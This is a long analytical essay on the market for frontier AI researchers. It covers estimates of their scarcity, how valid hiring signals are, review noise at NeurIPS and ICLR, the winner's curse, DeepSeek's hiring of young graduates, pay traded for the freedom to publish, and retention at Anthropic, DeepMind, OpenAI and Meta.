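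Sam Altman disagrees that capable researchers are scarce. He told CNBC in 2025 that many thousands of people, and probably tens or hundreds of thousands, were capable of the work that could lead to superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). He said some companies had simply decided to chase "a few shiny names".

These are all guesses, and they can't all be counting the same group, because if China alone has 200 such people, the whole world is unlikely to have only a couple of hundred. The speakers also have an interest in what people believe about scarcity. Recruiters earn more when clients think candidates are rare, and Altman was losing staff to Meta at the time, so he had good reason to suggest that those staff were replaceable. ByteDance's list is a little more reliable because the company meant to use it, but it counts only the people ByteDance had heard of and wanted, rather than everyone who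 could do the job.

Much of the disagreement disappears if Rao and the recruiter mean people who have already led a large training run, while Altman means people who could learn to. Few people have had the chance to lead one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If the trend holds, the number of such models will reach about 30 by early 2027 and pass 200 by early 2030.

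If ten people make the important decisions in each of those runs, thirty runs would give experience to at most 300 people, and to fewer if some people lead several. On the same assumption, the limit would be about 2,000 by 2030. So "a few hundred" is a believable estimate of how many people have this experience, and the number should grow quickly. But it depends on the number of large runs, which higher salaries don't directly increase.

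The labs decide who gets this experience. 华尔街见闻 reported that a single full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing, or even over a hundred million, so labs don't want to put a beginner in charge of one. ByteDance replaced the head of its main AI team, whose background was in search, recommendations and advertising, with Wu Yonghui, who had worked on Google's Gemini models. Even if Altman is right that thousands of people could do such a job, they can't prove it without access to enough computing power.

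The experience employers look for also keeps increasing. In 2024, few people in China had trained a model on 1,000 chips. Liu Yu, a research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, had used more than 4,000, and had to turn most investors away after leaving to start a company. Employers now look for people who have used 10,000. Someone who spends two years outside the field or at a university may no longer count as experienced.

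High pay can still help indirectly, by making it worthwhile for labs to train people. Suppose letting a newcomer lead a $50 million run raises its chance of failure by 10 percentage points, for an expected cost of $5 million. By keeping the newcomer, the lab recovers that in five years if an experienced leader costs $1 million a year more, or in six months if the difference is $10 million. But once the run succeeds, rivals know the newcomer can lead one and may immediately offer the higher salary. The lab would then have paid for training that benefits a rival, so labs probably train fewer people than the field needs.

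Some of the knowledge does spread to other labs. According to Epoch AI, this can happen when researchers gossip or move to labs with fewer chips, or when those labs reconstruct a method from public information. A researcher who leaves a large lab for a small one can teach colleagues who have never seen a run of that size. This happens less often when large labs pay more to keep such people.

### Whether AI makes researchers less scarce

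When workers become more expensive, employers look for substitutes. Arrow noted in 1958 that an employer could partly replace costly mathematicians with more computing, which would increase demand for electrical engineers and less qualified mathematicians. AI systems that write code and run experiments are a much more powerful substitute of this kind, and higher pay for researchers gives labs more reason to use them.

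Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing, enough for 1,000 large experiments, and each researcher can handle ten of them. The lab needs 100 researchers. If AI takes over most of the coding so that each researcher can handle 50 experiments, the lab needs only 20 researchers and no longer has a shortage.

But each of those 20 now directs $500 million of computing instead of $100 million, so a researcher whose choices make that computing 1% more valuable is worth an extra $5 million a year instead of $1 million. Automation can therefore make the best researchers more valuable even as it makes researchers in general less scarce. The lab might also buy more computing now that it can get more out of it. If it bought enough for 5,000 experiments, it would need all 100 researchers again.

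The best researchers will command a premium only as long as they choose experiments better than AI does. Axios reported that some researchers already think they have less and less time to earn extra pay for their expertise, because they expect AI to take over more of the work of improving AI. For now, automating that work still takes highly paid researchers. OpenAI has rehired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly to work on it.

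The same worry affects how students respond to high pay. If they think ahead, as Ryoo and Rosen found engineering students did, they will care about pay after they graduate, not pay today. Someone who expects the premium to last four years would do better to join a lab now than to start a five-year doctorate. One Chinese graduate student, already a highly paid intern, has heard that a permanent job could pay 3 million yuan a year. The student told the technology outlet 36Kr, in an article that 华尔街见闻 republished, that they wanted to graduate this year.

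Automation could also close the usual way into the field. AI labs need many bright young people for routine work, and some of them later become the few sought-after leaders who know how to run a large training project. If AI does the routine work, labs will save money on junior staff but will need another way to train future leaders.

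## How well employers can tell who is good

A lab has to choose its future leaders before it knows how well they will do, whether it trains them or hires them from rivals. It relies on signals, which are observable evidence of ability, such as an interview score, a publication or a past employer. The validity of a signal is its correlation with later performance. A perfect signal has a validity of 1, and one with a validity of 0 is no better than choosing at random.

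### How well hiring methods predict performance

In 1998, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised decades of research on hiring methods in a paper that has been cited more than 6,500 times. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains why many of its figures were too high. The table compares the 1998 figures with the newer estimates, which Sackett and co-authors first published in 2022.

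| Hiring method | Validity in Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Newer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers by fixed rules. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation, and its ratings correlate less than half as strongly with job performance.

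Many of the estimates fell because earlier summaries had adjusted them too far upwards. A company can only observe the later performance of people it hired. If it hired those with the highest scores, their scores are close together, which hides part of the correlation between scores and performance, so researchers adjust the figure upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and whose employers had usually chosen them in some other way. Earlier summaries made the same large adjustment for these studies, although the scores were more spread out and the correlation needed little adjustment.

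Even the best methods don't work equally well everywhere. Sackett and colleagues' figures imply that structured interviews have a validity of 0.18 or less in about one setting in ten. Employers can do better by combining methods. Validity averaged 0.47 across all possible combinations of five common methods.

These studies cover ordinary jobs. Validity is probably lower on a frontier lab's shortlist, where everyone is very good. Suppose a structured interview has a validity of 0.42 among all applicants. If interview scores on the shortlist are half as spread out, its validity there is about 0.23.

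The same person can also do well in one technical interview and badly in the next. Software engineers practise interviews anonymously on the website interviewing.io, which has scores for the same people from several interviewers. Lerner analysed 299 of these interviews in *Technical interview performance is kind of arbitrary. Here's the data*. Interviewers rated technical skill from 1 to 4, and a 3 was generally good enough to go forward. Engineers who averaged about 3 still failed as many as 22% of their interviews. A follow-up, *After a lot more data, technical interview performance really is kind of arbitrary*, covered 1,316 interviews with 259 people, only about a fifth of whom performed consistently.

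Assuming interview results are independent, a lab that required such an engineer to pass five interviews in a row would reject them 71% of the time, while a lab that went by the majority of three would reject them 12% of the time. Some of the variation may reflect real changes in skill, though, since people use the site to practise and presumably improve. The company also sells interview preparation, so it benefits if engineers think interviews are unpredictable.

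### More applicants or better judgement

Higher pay brings in more applicants, but an employer that judges them imperfectly may not gain much. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and the employer hires whoever scores highest. That person was probably lucky as well as able, so their ability is likely to be less exceptional than their score. On average,

expected ability of the person hired = validity × expected highest score

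where ability and scores are both measured in standard deviations above the average applicant. The highest of 100 scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the validity is 0.4, the person with that score has an expected ability of only 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0. The table shows the result for other cases.

| Validity | 10 applicants | 100 applicants | 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
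| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

At a validity of 0.4, going from 100 to 1,000 applicants raises the expected ability of the person hired from 1.0 to 1.3. Raising the validity to 0.6 with the same 100 applicants raises expected ability to 1.5. At a validity of 0.4, an employer would need about 7,000 applicants to reach 1.5.

Better judgement also makes bad hires less likely. At a validity of 0.4, the top-rated of 100 applicants has about a 14% chance of being worse than the average applicant. At 0.6, the chance is about 4%.

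Extra applicants of the same quality therefore improve hiring only slightly. The higher salary in the Mexican experiment drew about 26% more applicants, but going from 100 to 126 applicants at a validity of 0.4 raises the expected quality of the person hired by only 0.03 standard deviations. Higher pay helps far more by attracting better applicants and getting more of them to accept offers.

Suppose one standard deviation of ability makes a lab's $10 billion of computing 0.1% more efficient, which is worth $10 million a year. Raising the validity from 0.4 to 0.6 would then be worth $5 million a year for each person the lab hires in this way. That would pay for senior researchers to spend weeks assessing candidates. But 0.6 is an ambitious target, because the combinations of methods averaged 0.47.

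If ability is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people are far ahead of everyone else, a large pool is more valuable because it is more likely to include one of them. In an exponential distribution, the best of 100 people is about 4.2 standard deviations above average and the best of 1,000 is about 6.5. On a bell curve, the figures are 2.5 and 3.2.

The lab still has to recognise outstanding applicants. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is outstanding, and an assessment passes 90% of outstanding applicants and 1% of the others. Of 1,000 applicants, about 11 will pass, and each of them has only an 8% chance of being outstanding. If the assessment passes only 0.1% of the others, that chance rises to 47%.

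If a researcher is far enough ahead of other candidates, a bad interview may not hide it. But reputation, like ability, can be heavy-tailed. One famous result can make a researcher look ten times better than colleagues who did similar work, so the biggest reputations may owe more to luck than to ability.

### Why the highest bidder tends to overpay

Misjudging a researcher's value costs a lab more money when several labs want the same person. Suppose a researcher is worth $3 million a year to any lab, and each lab's estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of $1 million. The lab with the highest estimate will usually win, and that estimate is usually too high, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

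| Labs bidding | Average highest estimate | Average second-highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.6 million | $2.4 million |
| 5 | $4.2 million | $3.5 million |
| 10 | $4.5 million | $4.0 million |

If five labs each offer what they think a researcher is worth, the winner overpays by about $1.2 million a year. If the labs instead keep raising their offers until only one is left, the winner pays slightly more than the second-highest estimate, but still overpays by about $500,000. When only two labs bid this way, the winner underpays on average, because the lower estimate sets the price.

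A lab can protect itself from overpaying by offering less than it thinks a researcher is worth, especially when it has many rivals or knows little about the candidate. It will then lose some researchers to less careful labs.

The winner's curse depends on the researcher being worth about the same to every lab. A lab that bids more because it has a better use for someone isn't making a mistake. The example also assumes that labs make independent errors. If all five overrate the researcher because of the same famous paper, every offer will be too high, and each lab may take the others' offers as confirmation.

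An employer that knows more about a candidate than its rivals do can safely pay more. *Finding Great Developers* (2006), a post on the blog Joel on Software by Joel Spolsky, co-founder of the software company Fog Creek, explains how internships gave the company this advantage. About 200 students applied for each internship. Fog Creek phoned around ten of them and flew two or three to New York for interviews. The interns worked on real products for a summer, and the company then offered the best of them higher starting salaries than they could get elsewhere. Spolsky argued that this wasn't overpaying, because other employers had only interviewed these students and had to allow for the risk that they would turn out badly.

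Fog Creek paid to find out which interns were good, since it expected to take on two for every one it eventually employed. AI labs can also use internships to test doctoral students, but a senior researcher at a rival lab is unlikely to agree to a summer trial.

### Whether conference papers identify good researchers

Without a trial, a lab can look at what a researcher has published. In AI, the most prestigious papers usually appear at conferences, where volunteer reviewers score submissions and a committee chooses which to accept. NeurIPS, one of the leading conferences, has twice tested how consistent those choices are.

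In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence, the programme chairs of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were on both lists (revisited in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). About half the accepted papers would therefore have been different with another committee.

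The conference then grew more than fivefold and repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had chosen at random. Again, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

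The two committees agreed least about which papers deserved the highest honours. NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for talks and other special attention. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. A lab that pays extra for researchers with these honours may be paying mostly for luck.

Reviewers seem better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Cortes and Lawrence checked how often papers submitted to the 2014 NeurIPS conference had been cited seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. The accepted papers' scores were closer together, which would weaken any correlation, and citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Even so, Cortes and Lawrence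 concluded that the field should give less weight to papers at top conferences when judging researchers.

Luck matters less over a long record. Suppose a strong researcher has a 40% chance of getting each paper accepted and an average one has a 25% chance. If each submits four papers, the average researcher will do at least as well as the strong one 46% of the time. With 20 papers each, this falls to about 20%, but students rarely have that many papers when labs recruit them.

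Employers nevertheless respond to acceptances. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, another leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. Because ICLR publishes its reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, the study could compare accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar reviews, careers and backgrounds. It found that acceptance made people 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to move to a top technology firm within one to three years. In the study's preferred comparison, the effect was 2.9 points after one year and 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. For students and postdocs, it reached 9.4 points after three years.

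Chance probably decided many of these cases. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used ICLR data from 2017 to 2025 to simulate pairs of committees, and one version closely matched the disagreement NeurIPS measured in 2021. Some of the difference between the authors may still be real, because the accepted papers had slightly better average ratings even after Miserocchi and colleagues adjusted for other ratings and characteristics. Accepted authors may also have met recruiters at the conference. Among students and postdocs, acceptance slightly increased moves to smaller companies that sponsored the conference that year, but not to companies that sponsored it only in the year before or after.

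The study defines top firms as Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. It also doesn't measure how well the recruits performed. Acceptance is reasonable as one piece of evidence, since better papers are more likely to be accepted. But a lab that can judge papers itself could look for equally good researchers among authors whose papers were rejected, who should attract fewer competing offers.

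### What outsiders can't see

The census records showed that researchers publish much less after moving to industry, which makes their publications a less useful signal of ability. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that publications fall by about 57% five years after a move to a top firm, relative to those of people who took tenure-track university jobs. However, those who joined top firms became relatively more likely to publish highly cited AI papers. Rival employers may therefore see only the successes that the company was willing to publish. They can't see the failed experiments or secret results, which may be better evidence of judgement.

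Long author lists make it harder to tell who did what. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined five papers by the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. Of the 211 authors they analysed, 31 had contributed to all five, according to The Decoder's *US think tank warns of reverse brain drain in China's AI sector*. A recruiter could reasonably start with those 31, but couldn't tell from the names alone who had the important ideas and who carried them out.

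Colleagues often know who is good, so a lab that has hired someone from a rival can ask them who else there is good, although they may favour friends. The rival's managers should know even more, and can use that knowledge to decide which offers to match. Secrecy therefore gives the current employer an advantage and worsens the winner's curse for outside bidders, who tend to win the researchers they overvalue.

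### Whether good people are on the market

Spolsky argued that employers rarely see great developers among their applicants. A great developer might apply for four jobs in a career, while an incompetent one applies for thousands. Employers quickly recognise great developers' ability, so they can work wherever they like. If the two groups were equally common and incompetent developers each sent 1,000 applications, an employer would get 250 from them for every one from a great developer. Spolsky guessed that of 1,000 résumés, only about 30 were worth considering, and perhaps none came from a great developer.

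Dan Luu, a programmer who has worked at Google and Microsoft, replied in *Hiring and the market for lemons*. The title refers to George Akerlof's 1970 theory of used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, so owners of good cars keep them and the bad ones ("lemons") fill the market. Luu pointed out that the job market can't work this way if great developers are as easy to recognise as Spolsky thought. Another company could offer a great developer twice as much, and good people would change jobs often.

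Current employers don't always know who is good either, and an outside bidder can be better informed. Luu described a colleague, "Bob", who had rescued two projects by doing unglamorous work. Former colleagues knew how good Bob was, but the managers kept asking why simple tasks took so long, and paid Bob about half what another company would.

Luu guessed that about 400 of Spolsky's 1,000 applicants would be solid and 20 really good. Luu argued that companies miss them because they all use the same filters, such as experience at famous employers and standard coding interviews, and then compete for the same 30 people. Luu had never managed to get an underrated programmer hired, and one whom an employer rejected later became a star at Google.

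Neither writer had systematic data, and their guesses about the 1,000 applicants differ widely. Luu's account fits the erratic interview scores and the NeurIPS results better, since unreliable filters will reject many good people. Spolsky's is a useful warning for labs that advertise high salaries, because the people who apply most often may be those other employers keep rejecting.

In Luu's experience, low pay was the most common reason companies struggled to hire, and offers from employers in the same area differed by as much as a factor of six. Oracle and Alibaba built large cloud computing teams in Seattle by paying substantially more than their competitors, even though neither was a popular employer there. An employer can therefore get good people by paying more for the candidates everyone wants, or by finding those others have missed, which costs less in salaries but requires better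 judgement.

### Why employers prefer proven people

In lecture slides titled *Superstars & Mediocrities* (2026), the economist David Autor asks how much of the apparent scarcity of talent is due to talented people not being discovered. Terviö studied this question in a 2009 paper with nearly the same title. In Terviö's model, nobody knows how good newcomers are until they have done the job, and then everyone knows. Employees can't commit to staying, and newcomers can't afford to pay for their own trial.

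Suppose a lab has one position to fill for five years. A proven but mediocre researcher adds $2 million a year. One newcomer in ten is a star who adds $10 million a year, and the other nine add nothing, so a newcomer adds an average of $1 million in the first year. If the newcomer fails, the lab hires the mediocre researcher for the remaining four years.

| | Mediocre researcher throughout | Newcomer first |
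|---|---|---|
| Average value added over five years | $10 million | $12.2 million |
| Extra pay that rivals' bids force the lab to give a star | none | $3.2 million on average |
| What the lab keeps, before ordinary salaries | $10 million | $9 million |

Trying the newcomer creates more value overall but leaves the lab worse off. From the second year, rivals bid up a star's pay until the star receives all of the extra $8 million a year, so the lab gains only in the first year. On average, the one-in-ten chance of that $8 million is worth $0.8 million, while the nine-in-ten chance of losing a year of the mediocre researcher's work costs $1.8 million. The lab therefore hires the mediocre researcher.

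If every lab reasons this way, known stars become very expensive, and mediocre people keep jobs that newcomers might do better. High pay then results partly from labs' reluctance to try new people. In Terviö's model, the problem is worst when early signals of ability are poor and a trial is expensive, such as leading a large training run.

*The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö, 2022) examines four decades of data on football managers. More than a fifth of the experienced managers clubs hired had been worse than the average recent newcomer. About 40% were mediocre, meaning clubs would have done better in the long run by trying newcomers instead. Replacing them would have raised the average ability of managers by a modest 0.1 standard deviations.

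Most of a frontier lab's work is secret, unlike football results, which are public every week. A lab that discovers a good researcher may therefore have a year or two before rivals find out, which makes AI a less extreme case than Terviö's model. That delay can make it worthwhile to try newcomers, though the same secrecy also makes outside bidders overpay.

### DeepSeek's little-known graduates

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a lab that took the risk of hiring many young graduates, mostly from leading Chinese universities. Its R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025. According to a Stanford HAI brief on Zegart and Johnston's study, 89% of the 211 DeepSeek authors had studied or worked at a Chinese institution and only 24% had ever been connected with an American one, so American recruiters had probably never heard of most of them.

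Not all of DeepSeek's researchers were beginners. The Decoder reported that the 31 authors who worked on all five papers had an average of 1,554 citations each. A few highly cited people can raise such an average, and the count may include citations of DeepSeek's own papers, which the company could not have seen when it hired the authors. DeepSeek also treated admission to a leading Chinese university as a signal of ability, since getting in is very hard.

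Terviö's model predicts that rivals will bid for such people once they have proved themselves, and several did leave DeepSeek. Luo Fuli went to run an AI laboratory at the phone maker Xiaomi in November 2025, Wang Bingxuan joined Tencent soon afterwards, and Guo Daya joined ByteDance in April 2026, according to 冯 (2026), in *DeepSeek无人创业*. But few core researchers left overall, and news of departures became rare after DeepSeek raised outside money and gave share options to important and long-serving staff. Options let employees benefit from the company's success without leaving, so they partly solve the problem that employees in the model can't promise to stay.

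DeepSeek has since recruited more experienced people too. In May 2026, it added a former engineer from the trading firm Jane Street to the team that turns its models into agents (Chow, 2026, *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*). In September, it advertised about 150 jobs for engineers with two to ten years' experience (Tao, 2026, *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*). None of these jobs was in research, so DeepSeek may still be taking chances on young researchers. The hiring suggests that it values experience more for running large computer systems than for research.

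DeepSeek shows that a lab can build a leading model with many people whom its richer rivals had not tried to hire. But we can't conclude from one successful company that hiring unproven people usually works, because start-ups that tried it and failed are much less visible.

Larger Chinese companies also identify talented people whom other employers later hire. ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu increasingly train staff who then leave for start-ups, rival labs or other industries, according to ChinaTechNews. But a recruiter it quoted said that only about a dozen companies in China can still afford to spend heavily on pretraining. If that number keeps falling, fewer newcomers will get the chance to show they can do the work.

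## What researchers want besides money, and who stays

Researchers who want to train very large models can do so only at a company with enough computers, so such a company can attract them without offering the highest pay. Researchers may also take less money to work with better colleagues or to choose their own projects. The same attractions can help a lab keep people when a rival offers them more money.

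### Taking lower pay for a better job

Economists call extra pay that makes up for a drawback in a job a compensating differential. Suppose two labs differ only in whether researchers may publish their work, and three of ten researchers don't care about publishing. Each of the other seven would give up some pay to be able to publish, from $50,000 a year for the first to $100,000 for the second and so on, up to $350,000 for the last. The lab that forbids publishing can hire the three at its rival's pay. To hire six, it must pay $150,000 more than its rival, because the sixth person won't come for less. A small secretive lab may therefore pay nothing extra, while a large one has to pay enough to attract people who care a lot about publishing.

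Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (final journal version 2004), looked for this differential among biologists seeking permanent research jobs. Employers that allow publishing tend to hire stronger scientists, who earn more anywhere. If a strong scientist gets $80,000 from a company that allows publishing and a weaker one gets $60,000 from a company that doesn't, publishing seems to go with higher pay. Stern therefore compared offers made to the same person, using a sample of 66 biologists with 166 offers between them.

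Across the whole sample, jobs that allowed publishing paid about the same as jobs that didn't. Among offers to the same person, the jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less, or roughly $15,000 on an average salary of just over $60,000. Offers also tended to be lower where employers rewarded publishing or let scientists continue their earlier research.

The evidence for the 25% figure is limited, because more than nine in ten offers allowed publishing and perhaps a dozen did not. The difference also shrank and became only marginally significant when Stern left out university jobs. The survey also asked biologists to rank their offers, and only 16 of 53 ranked the best-paid one highest for freedom to choose projects. But chance alone would have produced about 21, since they had about 2.5 offers each.

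Not everyone makes this trade. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some would hardly give up publishing for any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who thought highly of their own ability, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give it up. They also cost more to hire when the job allowed publishing, so a lab can't get the best people cheaply just by letting them publish.

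In *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach also found that people value publishing for different reasons, and that some saw it as a burden. Others may want papers mainly to advance their careers, and Sauermann and Roach warned that they might accept lower pay now but ask for more later or leave. The respondents were answering about hypothetical jobs, whereas Stern's biologists had real offers.

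Many AI researchers give up much of their publishing when they move to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues estimated that five years after a move to a top technology firm, researchers' AI papers had fallen by about 46% relative to those of people who took tenure-track jobs, and their other computer science papers by about 65%. But these firms combine secrecy with higher pay and more computing power, so the moves don't show how much each one matters to researchers.

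### What happened when DeepMind restricted publishing

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the lab's recruitment weakened over the same period. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, suggested that the new rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

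Other things changed at the same time. Current and former staff also told Nolan about low morale, rivals' cash offers and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Those companies also keep much of their most valuable work secret, so the freedom to publish can't have been the main reason for most of these moves. Freedom to choose projects may have mattered more. DeepMind had moved most of the scientists behind AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, to other work, including its Gemini models. By August 2026, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left.

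### What AI researchers say they want

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published a survey of American AI researchers in 2023. Most academics who responded did not name computing power as a major reason they might leave for industry. This finding seems to contradict the professors who cited computing power when they joined labs in 2026.

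The survey's details explain some of the difference. CSET ran it in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 67% of the 410 people who completed it worked in academia (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024, *Resource Democratization*). Many of them did research that needed little computing, and 43% had not rejected any projects for lack of it in the previous two years. Those who used the most computing were more likely to call it an important factor in leaving academia, and the heaviest users among academics worried most about future access. People who train frontier models are much more like these heavy users than like the average respondent.

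Gelles and colleagues also asked respondents what had made their most important projects succeed. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of computing. About half said they would first hire researchers or engineers if their budget doubled, and about a fifth said they would first buy computing.

If researchers need talented people around them to succeed, a lab that hires one excellent researcher becomes more attractive to the next. Suppose each of ten candidates would take $100,000 a year less to work with a particular person. Hiring that person saves the lab up to $1 million a year on the ten salaries, which is one reason to pay a well-known researcher more than their own work is worth. The lab can quickly lose this advantage if that person leaves. When the AlphaFold researcher John Jumper left DeepMind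 for Anthropic in June 2026, two of his AlphaFold colleagues followed shortly afterwards.

Researchers' plans can also change once they see the alternatives. CSET's *Career Preferences of AI Talent* describes a 2019 survey in which most respondents said they had planned on an academic career when they began their doctorates. But by 2022, most new AI PhDs were going into industry.

More recent evidence about motives comes mainly from interviews. Top researchers told Axios that they care deeply about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. A recruiter described the motive as partly money and partly "some ego about changing the world". A financial adviser to wealthy technology workers said even clients with a lot of stock worry that their high earnings might end. People may understate to reporters how much money matters to them,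 so how they respond to rival offers is better evidence.

### Who stays at each lab

The most widely quoted retention figures come from the *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm. It used LinkedIn profiles to work out what share of recruits were still with their employer two years later. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, about 11% leave Anthropic each year, 12% leave DeepMind, 18% leave OpenAI and 20% leave Meta.

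These figures cover all employees, although press reports sometimes present them as figures for researchers. Meta's covers the whole company, because its AI unit has no separate LinkedIn page. The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind may be due to chance. If Anthropic's figure were based on 200 people, it would have a margin of error of five or six points. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to explain by chance.

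Turnover of 11% a year isn't especially low either. About 9% of engineers at large technology companies leave each year, according to SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026). The 9% figure includes long-serving staff, who tend to leave less often than recent recruits, and comes from a period when those companies were hiring less and people had fewer jobs to move to.

Zeki compared hires with departures using public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta three. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 hires per departure in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly two in the third quarter of 2026.

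Meta looks much worse in figures from People in AI, which also tracks staff through LinkedIn. In the 12 months to August 2026, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, as 宁明亮 (2026) reported in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. The losses were about 19% of its research scientists, close to the 20% a year that SignalFire's older figure implies for the whole company.

| Measure | People counted | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
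|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still employed after two years (SignalFire, May 2025) | All staff | 80% | 78% | 67% | 64% |
| Hires per departure (SignalFire, mid-2025) | Engineers | 2.68 | 1.17 (all of Google) | 2.18 | 2.07 |
| Hires per departure (Zeki, 2025) | Research and advanced engineering | 22 | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 5.7 | 3 |
| Hires per departure (People in AI, year to August 2026) | Research scientists | not given | not given | not given | 0.99 |

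The second row is from OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*, a summary of SignalFire's data.

Meta's ratios of three and 0.99 can both be right. Zeki's figure covers 2025, when Meta was hiring heavily for its new AI division, and includes engineers. The People in AI count runs well into 2026 and includes only research scientists. It also doesn't separate people Meta dismissed from those who chose to leave. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI research and infrastructure units in October 2025. If a third of those were research scientists, about 200 of the 785 departures were layoffs. Meta later laid off a tenth of its workforce and moved 20% to 30% of its software engineers to labelling data, with almost no notice. Gergely Orosz reports in *The Pulse* that resignations followed. Meta might have kept some of those engineers by paying them more, but giving them different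 work would have cost less.

### Why fast-growing labs look loyal

The number of hires per departure depends on growth as well as loyalty. If two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year, they are equally good at keeping people. But if one hires 100 and the other hires 1,000, the first has one hire per departure and the second has ten.

Zeki's figures allow a rough correction for growth. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If those rates also held in 2025, the ratios imply that Anthropic lost about seven people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21. So growth doesn't explain the whole difference.

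People in AI's figures for Anthropic are hard to reconcile with this. Its research staff grew by about 150% in a year, and nearly three quarters of them had joined within the previous 12 months. A group of 100 would have grown to 250, of whom only about 65 were there at the start, so about 35 of the original 100 had gone, not seven. Some may have stayed at Anthropic but dropped out of the count because their job titles changed. But the figures are too far apart to establish precisely how many researchers leave.

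Anthropic researchers had been at the company for a median of only 0.8 years, mostly because so many had just joined. A lab that more than doubles every year would have a median tenure of under a year even if nobody left. Rapid hiring also makes departures look rare, because new recruits have had little time to leave.

DeepMind probably gained specialists in language and multimodal models. Zeki reported a net loss in language models because these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. But DeepMind hired about two people for each one who left, so for every 100 leavers it lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31. Their share of the staff may still have fallen.

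### What online profiles leave out

All of these counts rely on what people publish about themselves, and some researchers update their profiles months late or have none. Job titles also vary. A lab may call its researchers "members of technical staff", a title that Zeki includes but a search for "research scientist" would miss. Differences in definitions may explain why Anthropic's ratio is 2.68 in SignalFire's data and 22 in Zeki's for about the same period.

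Profiles also can't show whether a departure was a loss. A lab that keeps 80% of its staff but loses its five best researchers may be worse off than one that keeps 67% and loses mostly weak ones. Netflix's policy of letting weaker staff go, for example, lowers its retention but is meant to improve its teams. Judging whether top pay retains the right people requires knowing how good the departing researchers were and why they left, and probably only the labs have that information.

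Anthropic comes first on each measure that includes it, but the counts don't show whether that is because of its pay, its mission or its growing success.

### Anthropic's refusal to match Meta

When Meta began making very large offers in the summer of 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would not match them. According to OODA Loop, he reasoned that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He also said employees were staying anyway.

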